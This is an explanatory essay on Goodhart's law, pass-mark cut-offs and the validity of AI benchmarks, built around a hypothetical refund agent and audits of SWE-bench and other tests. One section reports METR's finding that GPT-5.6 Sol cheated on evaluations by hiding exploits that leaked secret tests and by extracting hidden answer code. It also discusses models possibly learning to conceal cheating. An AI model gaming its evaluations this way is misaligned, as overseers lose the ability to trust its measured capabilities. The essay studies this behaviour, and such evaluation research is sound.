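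The simplest mechanism, called regressional, does not depend on anyone reacting to the measure. If the measure M is the goal G plus random error, options with a high M tend to have both a high G and a lucky error. Suppose the company chooses among agents whose true pass rates average 70 percent, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, roughly the same as the sampling error on 50 cases. An agent that scores 80 then has an expected true rate of only about 75, because about half of its lead over the average is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' theorem gives the correction. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law does not seem to have been about this at all. That seems right, since Goodhart referred to pressure for control, and an agent can score well by luck even if nobody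 has tuned it.

In the extremal form, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Perhaps the company's early agents failed mainly by refusing genuine refunds, so the agents that paid most readily both scored higher and served customers better. An engineer who keeps selecting for readiness to pay eventually gets an agent that pays every genuine claim but also pays many impostors. If only two of the 50 cases involve impostors, these mistakes will hardly lower the score. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply and typical cases give no sign of the change.

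The causal form arises when someone changes something that accompanies good performance but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned judge of quality, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a judge can learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The refund company's engineers might notice that successful agents quote the refund policy and instruct theirs to quote it every time. The causal form doesn't require dishonesty, but it also includes the crudest case, in which a person alters the scores.

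In the adversarial form, another party acts on the measure to serve its own goals. A vendor who is paid on release might obtain the 50 cases and write a special instruction for each. Manheim and Garrabrant call responses to such incentives cobra effects, after a story, which they treat as doubtful, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An adversary can also exploit the other mechanisms, for instance by submitting 20 mediocre agents and relying on one to pass by luck.

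The distinction matters when the company chooses a remedy. Adding cases reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't address an instruction to quote the policy, and it stops the vendor only if the vendor has no access to the new cases.

### Whether further selection is useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to the goal G as selection on the measure M becomes stricter (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). They write M = G + ξ, where ξ is the gap between measure and goal, and assume in most of their results that the size of the gap is independent of the goal. The effect on G depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly the probability falls as gaps get larger.

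An example with invented numbers shows why. The score has no upper limit, and the cut-off is 100. Candidate A is truly worth 90, so it passes only if the gap adds at least 10 points. Candidate B is worth 80 and needs at least 20. The table gives each candidate's average score when it passes.

| Distribution of the gap | A (true value 90) | B (true value 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 105.3 | 103.7 |
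| Exponential, mean 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | 105 | 110 |

With a normal gap, a candidate that needs more luck to pass tends to exceed the cut-off by less, so a higher score still indicates a better candidate. With an exponential gap, the expected excess is the same however much luck was needed, so scores above the cut-off carry no information about value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless but harmless. With a power-law gap, the expected excess grows in proportion to the luck needed, so the worse candidate gets the higher average score. In this strong form of the law, selecting for higher scores lowers the true value of what is selected. In their example with a power-law gap and a goal between 0 and 1, more selection first raised the expected goal and then sharply reduced it, until it was no better than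 with no selection.

The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. If both the goal and the error follow power laws but exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, M remains an excellent guide even at the top. In the unfavourable cases, however, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

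They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown. The measure used to choose among 100,000 settings had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal but underestimated the drift. The setting with the highest measured value, 61,099, had a true value of 986, whereas the best available setting had a true value of 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple and does not show how common such cases are.

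Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap between measure and goal is independent of the goal. When the gap and the goal are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers falls to zero, but the expected goal keeps rising with the cut-off. They call this case benign. In a second example, large gaps tend to occur where the goal is low. Stricter selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the gap's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the simple rule about tails predicts. Predicting the effect of selection therefore also requires knowing whether the measure overrates the worst options most.

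The refund company cannot apply these limits directly, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent. But the losses an agent can cause have no maximum, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that a heavy tail of very bad outcomes would be dangerous in this way. They call that argument speculative because their theorems assume independence.

### What a cut-off adds

Under the company's rule, an engineer gains a great deal from the 40th pass and nothing from the 41st, so the pass mark limits the pressure to raise scores beyond it. An engineer whose agent passes 25 cases has little prospect of release, and one whose agent passes 45 has already secured it, so both have less reason to work on the score than an engineer whose agent passes 38 or 39. Effort and manipulation therefore concentrate just below the pass mark. Either can produce bunching, an excess of scores just on the favourable side of a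 cut-off, which economists have measured in many real settings.

Suppose true scores are spread evenly, with 100 systems in every five-point band, and ignore sampling error. Anyone can easily add 5 points to a score but does so only if it changes the decision at the cut-off of 80. The 100 systems with true scores of 75 to 80 then appear at 80 to 85, alongside the 100 systems whose true scores are in that band.

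| Band | Systems truly in it | Systems reported in it |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 100 | 100 |
| 75–80 | 100 | 0 |
| 80–85 | 100 | 200 |
| 85–90 | 100 | 100 |

Half of the systems reported at 80 to 85 are below standard. The mean reported score in this range is 82.5, but the true mean is 80, because the systems with inflated scores average 77.5 and the rest average 82.5. A system reported at 83 is equally likely to be a true 83 or a true 78, and the score alone doesn't show which. Scores above 85 remain accurate. A company with a second cut-off at 60 would have the same problem just above 60.

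The pattern depends on how people inflate scores. If they added only the points they needed, all 100 inflated systems would be reported at exactly 80, and a score of 81 would be trustworthy again. If every system instead gained 5 points, whether or not it needed them, the company could subtract 5 from each score or raise its pass mark to 85 without losing any information, because the damage comes from mixing inflated and honest scores.

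### Designing the test around falsification

Raising the mark to 85 would also hurt anyone who didn't inflate their score, since an honest 83 would fail. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta found in *Test Design under Falsification* (2022) that the best test may nevertheless have this effect. In their model, the test is designed for a side that wants to approve only candidates that meet a baseline standard. The other side wants approval whether or not the standard is met, and can secretly falsify what the test examines, at some loss to itself.

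The best test sets a working standard above the baseline, so even candidates that meet the baseline have to falsify to reach the working standard. It also gives candidates below the baseline some chance of approval, which makes falsifying all the way to the working standard less attractive.

For example, suppose a vendor gains 100 from approval and loses 10 for each point it falsifies. If the pass mark is 80, every vendor whose agent's true score is above 70 will pass, falsifying points where necessary. If the mark is 90, only agents with true scores above 80 will pass, and these are the agents the company wants to approve.

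If each falsified point costs only 4, approval is worth up to 25 falsified points, and the company would need a mark of 105, which a percentage scale does not allow. A mark of 100 would let through every agent above 75. The company could instead approve a reported 100 for certain, give any score from 80 to 99 a 20 percent chance, and reduce that chance by 4 percentage points for every point below 80. A vendor whose agent is truly at 78 then has a 12 percent chance without falsifying, which is worth 12. Falsifying to 100 would cost 88 and secure an approval worth 100, so the net gain would also be 12. If vendors who gain nothing by falsifying stay honest, agents between 75 and 80 are approved 10 percent of the time on average, instead of always. Vendors with agents above 80 still gain by falsifying up to 100, or at least lose nothing.

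Such a test would be hard to defend to customers, because it releases some substandard agents at random and makes good vendors falsify their results. It also depends on knowing what falsification costs. The more usable result is that a company with some means of detecting falsified results can give suspicious scores less weight, which makes falsifying less worthwhile without fines.

### Secret, random and changing tests

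Keeping the cases secret makes falsification harder, since a vendor cannot write instructions for requests it has never seen. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases are sensible, so they must trust whoever wrote them. Secrecy also becomes less effective as vendors resubmit their agents. A vendor who changes how an agent handles late requests can learn from the new total which treatment the company counts as correct. The company can slow this down by reporting only pass or fail, but honest engineers then learn less about what to fix.

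Drawing the cases at random from a larger pool limits the value of a leak. Suppose a vendor has obtained 50 cases and its agent passes all of them, although its true pass rate is 75 percent. The agent scores 100 percent on a fixed suite of those cases. If the company instead draws 50 cases from a pool of 500 that includes the leaked ones, the expected score is 77.5 percent, because only about one case in ten is familiar. The drawbacks are that the company has to write ten times as many cases and that two agents may face draws of different difficulty, which makes them harder to compare fairly.

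Randomising the pass mark is less effective. If the company picks a mark evenly between 75 and 85 after the test, an agent whose true score is 77 passes 20 percent of the time, and adding 5 points raises this to 70 percent. Under a fixed mark of 80, the same 5 points would raise its chance from zero to certainty. Randomising halves the largest gain from cheating, but cheating now improves the chances of every agent between 70 and 85. An honest agent at 82 also fails 30 percent of the time.

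Changing the suite for each release makes leaked cases from earlier releases useless. But someone must then write new cases every time, and experts must judge their difficulty again. Otherwise, a fall from 82 to 78 might mean only that the new cases are harder. Reusing some old cases makes results easier to compare across releases but weakens the protection against leaks. None of these defences helps if the cases measure the wrong thing, because secret cases can represent customers as poorly as public ones.

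### When the system under test does the gaming

So far in this section, people have done the gaming, but AI models can do it too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its experiments to capture adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. It warned that later models might. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, encountered a severe version of the problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

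METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software.

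| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. If a developer had set a danger line at 40 hours, a working week, the model would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two, for the same behavior. Counting cheating as failure is the lenient choice here, as with undecided cases on the break-in suite. Counting it as success overstates the model's ability, because finding an answer in hidden code does not show that a model can do the long task. It does show some skill at getting around restrictions, which a safety assessor would also want to know about.

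METR relied on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities, and treated none of the three numbers as decisive. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions in response, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

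METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse misbehaviour. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Goodhart's law applies to the rate of detected cheating too, since training a model to lower that rate could make it more honest or just better at hiding its cheating. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which gives the model less reason to hide its intentions there.

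### Is distortion inevitable?

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional gap unavoidable for any inexact measure. But they note that options above the threshold still have a higher expected G than options in general, so a measure can help people choose even when it exaggerates quality.

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) presents a computer model in which competitors divide their effort between a measure and a social goal. Corruption settles at a level that depends on how much information the measure contains and how much people want to do their jobs well, so the paper is less absolute than its title suggests. The model represents that information as the cosine of the angle between measure and goal. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so effort aimed entirely at the measure advances the goal half as much as effort aimed at the goal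 itself. At 90 degrees it contributes nothing, and at larger angles it does harm. Training an agent on many varied refund requests would be at a small angle, while teaching it 50 answers, or writing software tests only to raise a coverage figure, would be close to 90 degrees. The model shows how such a balance could arise but does not measure where any real organisation stands.

A target is more likely to advance the goal if the easiest ways to raise the score also improve the work, and if cheating is harder than real improvement. It also helps if people care about the goal for its own sake, and if selection stops before it reaches scores at which the measure no longer tracks the goal. These conditions are sometimes met. At least one hospital target did help patients.

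Even a heavily gamed target can do more good than harm. Suppose that, among the systems with true scores of 75 to 80, some builders raise their true scores by 5 points while the others only inflate theirs. Suppose also that a failure loses twice what a success gains (L = 2B), and that review works as before, at a cost of 0.2B and catching half of the mistakes. An average system in this band is worth 0.35B per request under review. If the company releases it without review, it is worth 0.325B when the builder has only inflated the score, a loss of 0.025B, and 0.475B when the builder has improved the system, a gain of 0.125B. Leaving aside the cost of the improvements, the target does net good as long as more than one builder in six improves the system.

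This tolerance for gaming disappears when a failure loses four times what a success gains. Each inflated system then loses the company 0.25B per request. Genuinely improving a system from 77.5 to 82.5 and then releasing it without review gains nothing, because a system at 82.5 would still be worth more under review. At that ratio, the 80 percent target would not be worthwhile whatever the share of honest builders, though a higher target might be.

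## Audits of whether passing means what it is taken to mean

The refund company could still release a bad agent because its checks are wrong, even if it enlarged its suite, kept the cases secret and caught every cheat. If a check covers only the amount paid, an agent can pass it by sending the right sum to the wrong customer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users think it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

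*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence that a test measures the property it is meant to measure (construct validity). Content validity means that the cases represent every important part of the property, so a refund suite with no attempted fraud would lack it. Predictive validity means that scores predict later performance, here with real customers. A test should also agree with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

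### Two errors and how to look for them

A suite can pass bad work or fail good work. To find these errors, an auditor reviews individual cases, checks whether the instructions and tests match, asks experts to judge the outputs independently, and compares their judgments with the suite's results.

Suppose experienced refund staff recheck all 50 cases of the agent that scored exactly 40, and decide that 7 of the 40 passes were wrong and 1 of the 10 failures was correct. That means the agent handled 34 cases properly, or 68 percent, and belongs in the review zone. Checking only the failures would have raised its score to 41, and checking only the passes would have lowered it to 33. Published audits of AI tests mostly check only one of these groups, so they find only one kind of error.

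### Good work that fails

The best-documented audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. A model receives an issue (usually a bug report) from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch passes if the tests for the issue now succeed and the older tests still do.

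To remove faulty problems from this benchmark, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4 percent.

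In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For one mathematical library, the original programmer had fixed three issues in a single patch, and the problem description covered only one of them while the tests covered all three. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

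The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 percent. Even this minimum is well above the 5 to 10 percent estimated earlier by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Some of the difference may come from how strictly each group defined a flawed problem.

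With 16 percent of the problems faulty, a model that failed all 82 of them would have to solve 400 of the other 418, or 95.7 percent, to score 80 percent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before the audit, and some of that gain may not reflect greater skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. A model that has seen the answer can therefore pass a faulty test that a competent model might fail.

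OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, although its evidence of leaked answers also counted against its own model. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the company's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

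An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, who made the final judgment, confirmed 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and as a group counted 249 as broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent. Unlike the 59.4 percent, this estimate refers to the whole public set. It could still be too low, because nobody reviewed the tasks the filter had cleared as closely. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

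Models could still pass some of the broken tasks. The model that scored 80.3 percent passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in 4.1 percent, the largest disagreement between the two. A suite can have this fault even if it runs every line of a program, because it may not check the results. These tests raise the score while other faults lower it, so nobody can correct an 80 on this benchmark by simply adding or subtracting 30 points.

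### Bad work that passes

METR (2026) tested whether the people who maintain the projects in SWE-bench Verified would accept patches that had passed the benchmark. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, they decided whether they would merge it (add it to the project) or ask for changes.

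The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, again without knowing the source. All 47 had gone into the projects years before, yet the maintainers would have merged only about 68 percent of them. METR treated the rejections as noise in human judgment and divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the benchmark's pass rates were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' merge rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for noise. The baseline is uncertain, since 32 merges out of 47 are compatible with a true rate from about 54 to 80 percent. Even at 54 percent, the gap would be around 16 points.

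Whether these rejections show the tests are invalid depends on what the user wants from a pass. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, which anyone would count as bad work. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which would matter to a company that has to maintain the code for ten years but might not matter to one that needs a one-off script.

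The review also differed from ordinary practice. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Knowing this may have made them more lenient. However, a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore presents its finding as evidence about how to interpret a benchmark pass, not as a claim that the models are incapable of producing acceptable patches.

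METR also made a small check for good work that fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4 percent, because OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether it had rejected one. A patch can deserve to fail even when the test is unfair. OpenAI had also sought out the problems where unfair tests were most likely.

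### Passes reached by a poor route

Sometimes an agent produces correct work in a way that gives little reason to trust its next attempt. Kolli and colleagues' finance agent, which took plausible answers from the wrong tables, was one example. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such passes in records of a coding agent run with eight models on SWE-bench Verified.

Their program labels each step as exploring the code, changing it, checking the result or bookkeeping. For each task, it merges several successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. It then scores every other run from 0 to 100 on how much of the map the run covers and how orderly its progress is. Runs lose points if they repeat failed edits, cycle through the same steps or never check the result. There were enough successful runs to build maps for 47 tasks, which gave 1,136 passing runs to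 assess.

Sahoo and colleagues call 20.2 percent of these passes "Ideal", 69.1 percent "Solid" and 10.7 percent "Lucky". They divide the 122 lucky passes by cause:

| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Short solution with no checking | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

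The label covers quite different kinds of passes. The 41 partial fixes, 3.6 percent of all passes, are bad work in the same way as the patches METR's maintainers rejected. The 15 unusual but valid solutions may have nothing wrong with them. The rest matter most where an agent's failed attempts do harm. A coding agent can try six edits and keep the one that works, but a refund agent that pays six customers to find the right one loses the money it paid the other five.

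The 10.7 percent depends on another cut-off, a score of 47, below which a pass counts as lucky. Sahoo and colleagues took this number from a pilot study, where a cut-off of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones on a related but different score. They rounded it up and applied it to the quality score, which gives every passing run 10 points for having passed. They describe the cut-off of 70 for an ideal run as a convention. Human and AI annotators agreed closely on the labels for individual steps, but that doesn't establish that runs below 47 lead to more trouble in use.

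Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3 percent, but 0.5 percent of Opus 4.5's passes were lucky, compared with 18.7 percent of Opus 4.6's. A company that looked only at pass rates would see the 10.6-point gap and miss the larger difference in how often passes were lucky.

### A cut-off fitted to experts' opinions

An auditor can also use experts' verdicts to choose the pass mark. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 tasks junior investment bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet to value a takeover. Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria per task, weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). An AI grader checks the finished files, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

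To find out what a score meant in practice, Lau and colleagues collected 172 ratings from 21 bankers of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The bankers said how close each piece was to something they would send to their boss, on a scale from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send). Nobody gave a 5. Lau and colleagues therefore counted a 4, "needs light edits", as acceptable too, and looked for the score that best separated acceptable work from the rest. They measured this by relative risk:

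relative risk = (share acceptable at or above the cut-off) / (share acceptable below it).

The best cut-off was 0.8, and work that scored above it was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work that scored below it. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to call a piece of work acceptable if the first banker had done so as if the first had not. Lau and colleagues conclude that the score predicts a banker's opinion nearly as well as another banker does.

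This is much better support for an 80 percent line than most organisations have, but the 3.35 is probably too high. Lau and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest ratio, and the highest of several estimates is usually partly luck, like the best of an engineer's five runs. The effect is weaker here than with independent runs because the candidate cut-offs share most of their ratings. It is strongest for high cut-offs, which leave few pieces of work above the line. The 3.68 for pairs of bankers was not picked as the highest of several estimates, so the comparison favours the score. Lau and colleagues could remove this advantage by choosing the cut-off on half of the ratings and calculating the ratio on the other half, much as Chatrath and colleagues did with their confidence levels.

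Relative risk also doesn't measure what share of passes are acceptable. If 10 percent of the work below the line were acceptable, a ratio of 3.35 would mean that 34 percent above it was, and most passes would still be unacceptable. If 25 percent below the line were acceptable, the share above it would be 84 percent. A company that relies on a pass needs to know the share above the line, because that is the share of acceptable work it will get.

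On the benchmark, GPT-5.4, the best model, scored above 0.8 on 16 percent of tasks but met every critical criterion on only 2 percent. Bankers had confirmed that failing any critical criterion would make the work unfit to show a client. So the grader found at least one such failure in about seven in eight of the outputs that scored above 0.8. Some of these failures are the grader's mistakes, since in a separate check it failed about 7 percent of the criteria that human graders passed. Still, a pass at 0.8 seems to mean roughly that the work is worth a colleague's time to correct, and a manager who read it as permission to send the file would often send a client unfit work.

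The bankers' judgments were also fallible. In another part of the study, bankers compared two pieces of work side by side. When researchers questioned them afterwards, many admitted that they had forgotten to check whether important spreadsheet values came from formulas or had been typed in, a check their profession regards as essential. Together with the 68 percent baseline in METR's study, this suggests that an auditor should have several experts judge the same work and should report how often they agree.

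### How often test designers check validity

These audits cover a few well-known tests. For their review, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept papers that tested the capabilities of language models, reported results, used text or images, and introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A language model screened the papers first, and 29 experts then selected and assessed 445 of them.

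| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) concerned properties whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define the property, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative cases and examine models' errors. They also ask designers to disclose reused material, check for leaked answers, use statistics and argue explicitly for the test's validity.

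The counts describe what designers wrote in their papers, so a benchmark whose designers offered no evidence of validity might still be valid. The 53.4 percent includes weak arguments as well as strong ones. One main reviewer assessed each paper, and when a second reviewer repeated the work for 46 of them, average agreement beyond chance was only 0.52. The review also leaves out tests that companies developed but did not publish at these conferences, so it probably misses most private validation suites.

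Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity with data by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each was supposed to measure and compared the resulting rankings of models. Benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings from capability benchmarks were often too similar across properties, with a test of knowledge and a test of reasoning agreeing as closely as two tests of reasoning did.

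Developers use BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, to look for bias in models. It is often the only bias test they report when they release a commercial model. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. If a developer required 80 percent on BBQ, a model might pass by reasoning better, with no change in how it treats people.

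### Ranking well and passing a mark

Defenders of imperfect tests can reply that even inaccurate scores let a buyer choose the best system, if better systems generally score higher. METR accepts this and says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. Lau and colleagues also have evidence for it. When bankers compared work by GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 without knowing which was which, their overall preference matched the scores in 97.8 percent of the comparisons that produced a winner. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were much closer, the figure was 75.9 percent.

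But a test can rank systems in the correct order and still pass all of them when they should fail, or fail all of them when they should pass. Suppose the refund company is considering three agents and has two test suites, one with loose checks and one with overly strict ones.

| Agent | True pass rate | Loose suite | Strict suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 88% | 55% |
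| C | 85% | 95% | 72% |

Both suites put the agents in the correct order. With a pass mark of 80, all three agents pass the loose suite and none pass the strict one, although only C deserves to be released. Evidence about ranking would not reveal the problem, because adding 20 points to every score leaves the order unchanged. To decide whether to release any of them, the company needs to know how many refunds an agent that scores 80 handles properly.

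Experts' verdicts on a sample of outputs can supply that link, but it may not hold for the next system. METR's maintainers rejected GPT-5's patches for poor code quality much more often than the Anthropic models' patches, so the same test score meant different things for different models. Lau and colleagues fitted their 0.8 cut-off to the work of two models and then used it to report pass rates for nine. The cut-off may suit the other seven, but bankers would have to rate those models' work to find out. The refund company likewise needs new ratings whenever it replaces the model behind its agent, even if the new model's score is the same.

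## Experiments on how people read scores and labels

Under the refund company's rule, an agent with 39 passes goes to a reviewer and one with 40 is released, but the manager has little reason to think one is much better than the other. If all true pass rates were equally likely before the test, the chance that an agent's true rate is at least 80 percent is 31 percent with 39 passes and 44 percent with 40. People who see a score only as above or below the cut-off may still describe the two agents differently, trust them differently, or check one less carefully.

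### Counting sides instead of weighing evidence

*The Binary Bias* (2018), by the psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, reports six studies of how people sum up mixed evidence, with 1,851 participants in total. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one in which 605 people each read 17 claims about a link between two things. Depending on the group, the claims were scientific reports, eyewitness testimony, social judgments or consumer reviews. One claim might be that a new medication made hunger 2 times more likely, and another that it made hunger 4 times less likely. Participants then chose the rating that best matched their overall impression.

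Fisher and Keil compared the ratings with an "imbalance score", the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, counting strong and weak claims alike. The ratings tended to follow this score. They also depended on which claim a participant had read first.

Counting the reports on each side can reverse a conclusion. Suppose three reports find that a drug makes hunger 2 times more likely and two find that it makes hunger 4 times less likely. The imbalance score is +1, which suggests that the drug increases hunger. But a fourfold reduction is two halvings, so the five reports contain three doublings and four halvings, and the average effect is a decrease in hunger.

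Fisher and Keil found the same tendency when people read bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, compared menu prices, or judged which factories emitted more carbon dioxide. The results show that people give too much weight to which side of a boundary a number falls on, but not that they ignore its size altogether. A cut-off of 80 percent is also not a natural boundary, unlike the one between "more likely" and "less likely". Fisher thinks people use either an explicit midpoint or one they infer, and a company that prints scores in green and red supplies an explicit one.

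Suppose the company reports results for eight types of request and marks a result green if it is 80 percent or above. Agent A scores 81 on six types and 30 on two. Agent B scores 79 on five and 100 on three.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Green types | 6 | 3 |
| Red types | 2 | 5 |
| Imbalance score | +4 | −2 |
| Average score | 68% | 87% |

A manager who counts colours prefers A, although B has the much higher average and no type on which it does badly.

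### Researchers on either side of p = 0.05

Scientists have also used a pass mark for about a century. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. In *Science doesn't need to be so complicated*, Cabreros traces this cut-off to an offhand rule of thumb that the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1925.

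*Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (McShane and Gal, 2016) tested how the 0.05 threshold for p-values affects people who know it well. Participants included researchers who had published in leading medical and economics journals, and the editorial board of *Psychological Science*. In one question, patients in group A had lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and patients in group B 7.5 months, with a p-value of 0.27 for the difference. Participants had to say which group had lived longer on average. The answer options referred only to the patients in the study, so the p-value was irrelevant and the correct answer was group A. Yet researchers were more likely to get such questions wrong when the p-value was above 0.05.

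In a second study, McShane and Gal asked researchers to judge how future patients would fare, and the p-value again affected the answers. The effect was weaker, though still present, when researchers had to choose a treatment.

McShane and Gal (2017) then put similar questions to statisticians who had published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. In one scenario from *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, 52 percent of patients recovered on drug A and 44 percent on drug B, with a p-value of 0.025. Participants chose the drug they would take to maximise their own chance of recovery. The statisticians too tended to answer according to whether the p-value was above or below 0.05.

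The calculations in the table show how little the line should matter to that choice. The recovery rates stay at 52 and 44 percent, and only the number of patients changes. The last column applies if nobody had a reason to favour either drug before the study.

| Patients per drug | p-value | Chance that drug A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 275 | 0.060 | 97.0% |
| 325 | 0.041 | 97.9% |
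| 400 | 0.024 | 98.8% |

As the sample grows from 275 to 325 patients, the result becomes significant, but the chance that A is better rises by less than one percentage point. Even with 100 patients, someone who cares only about recovery should choose A.

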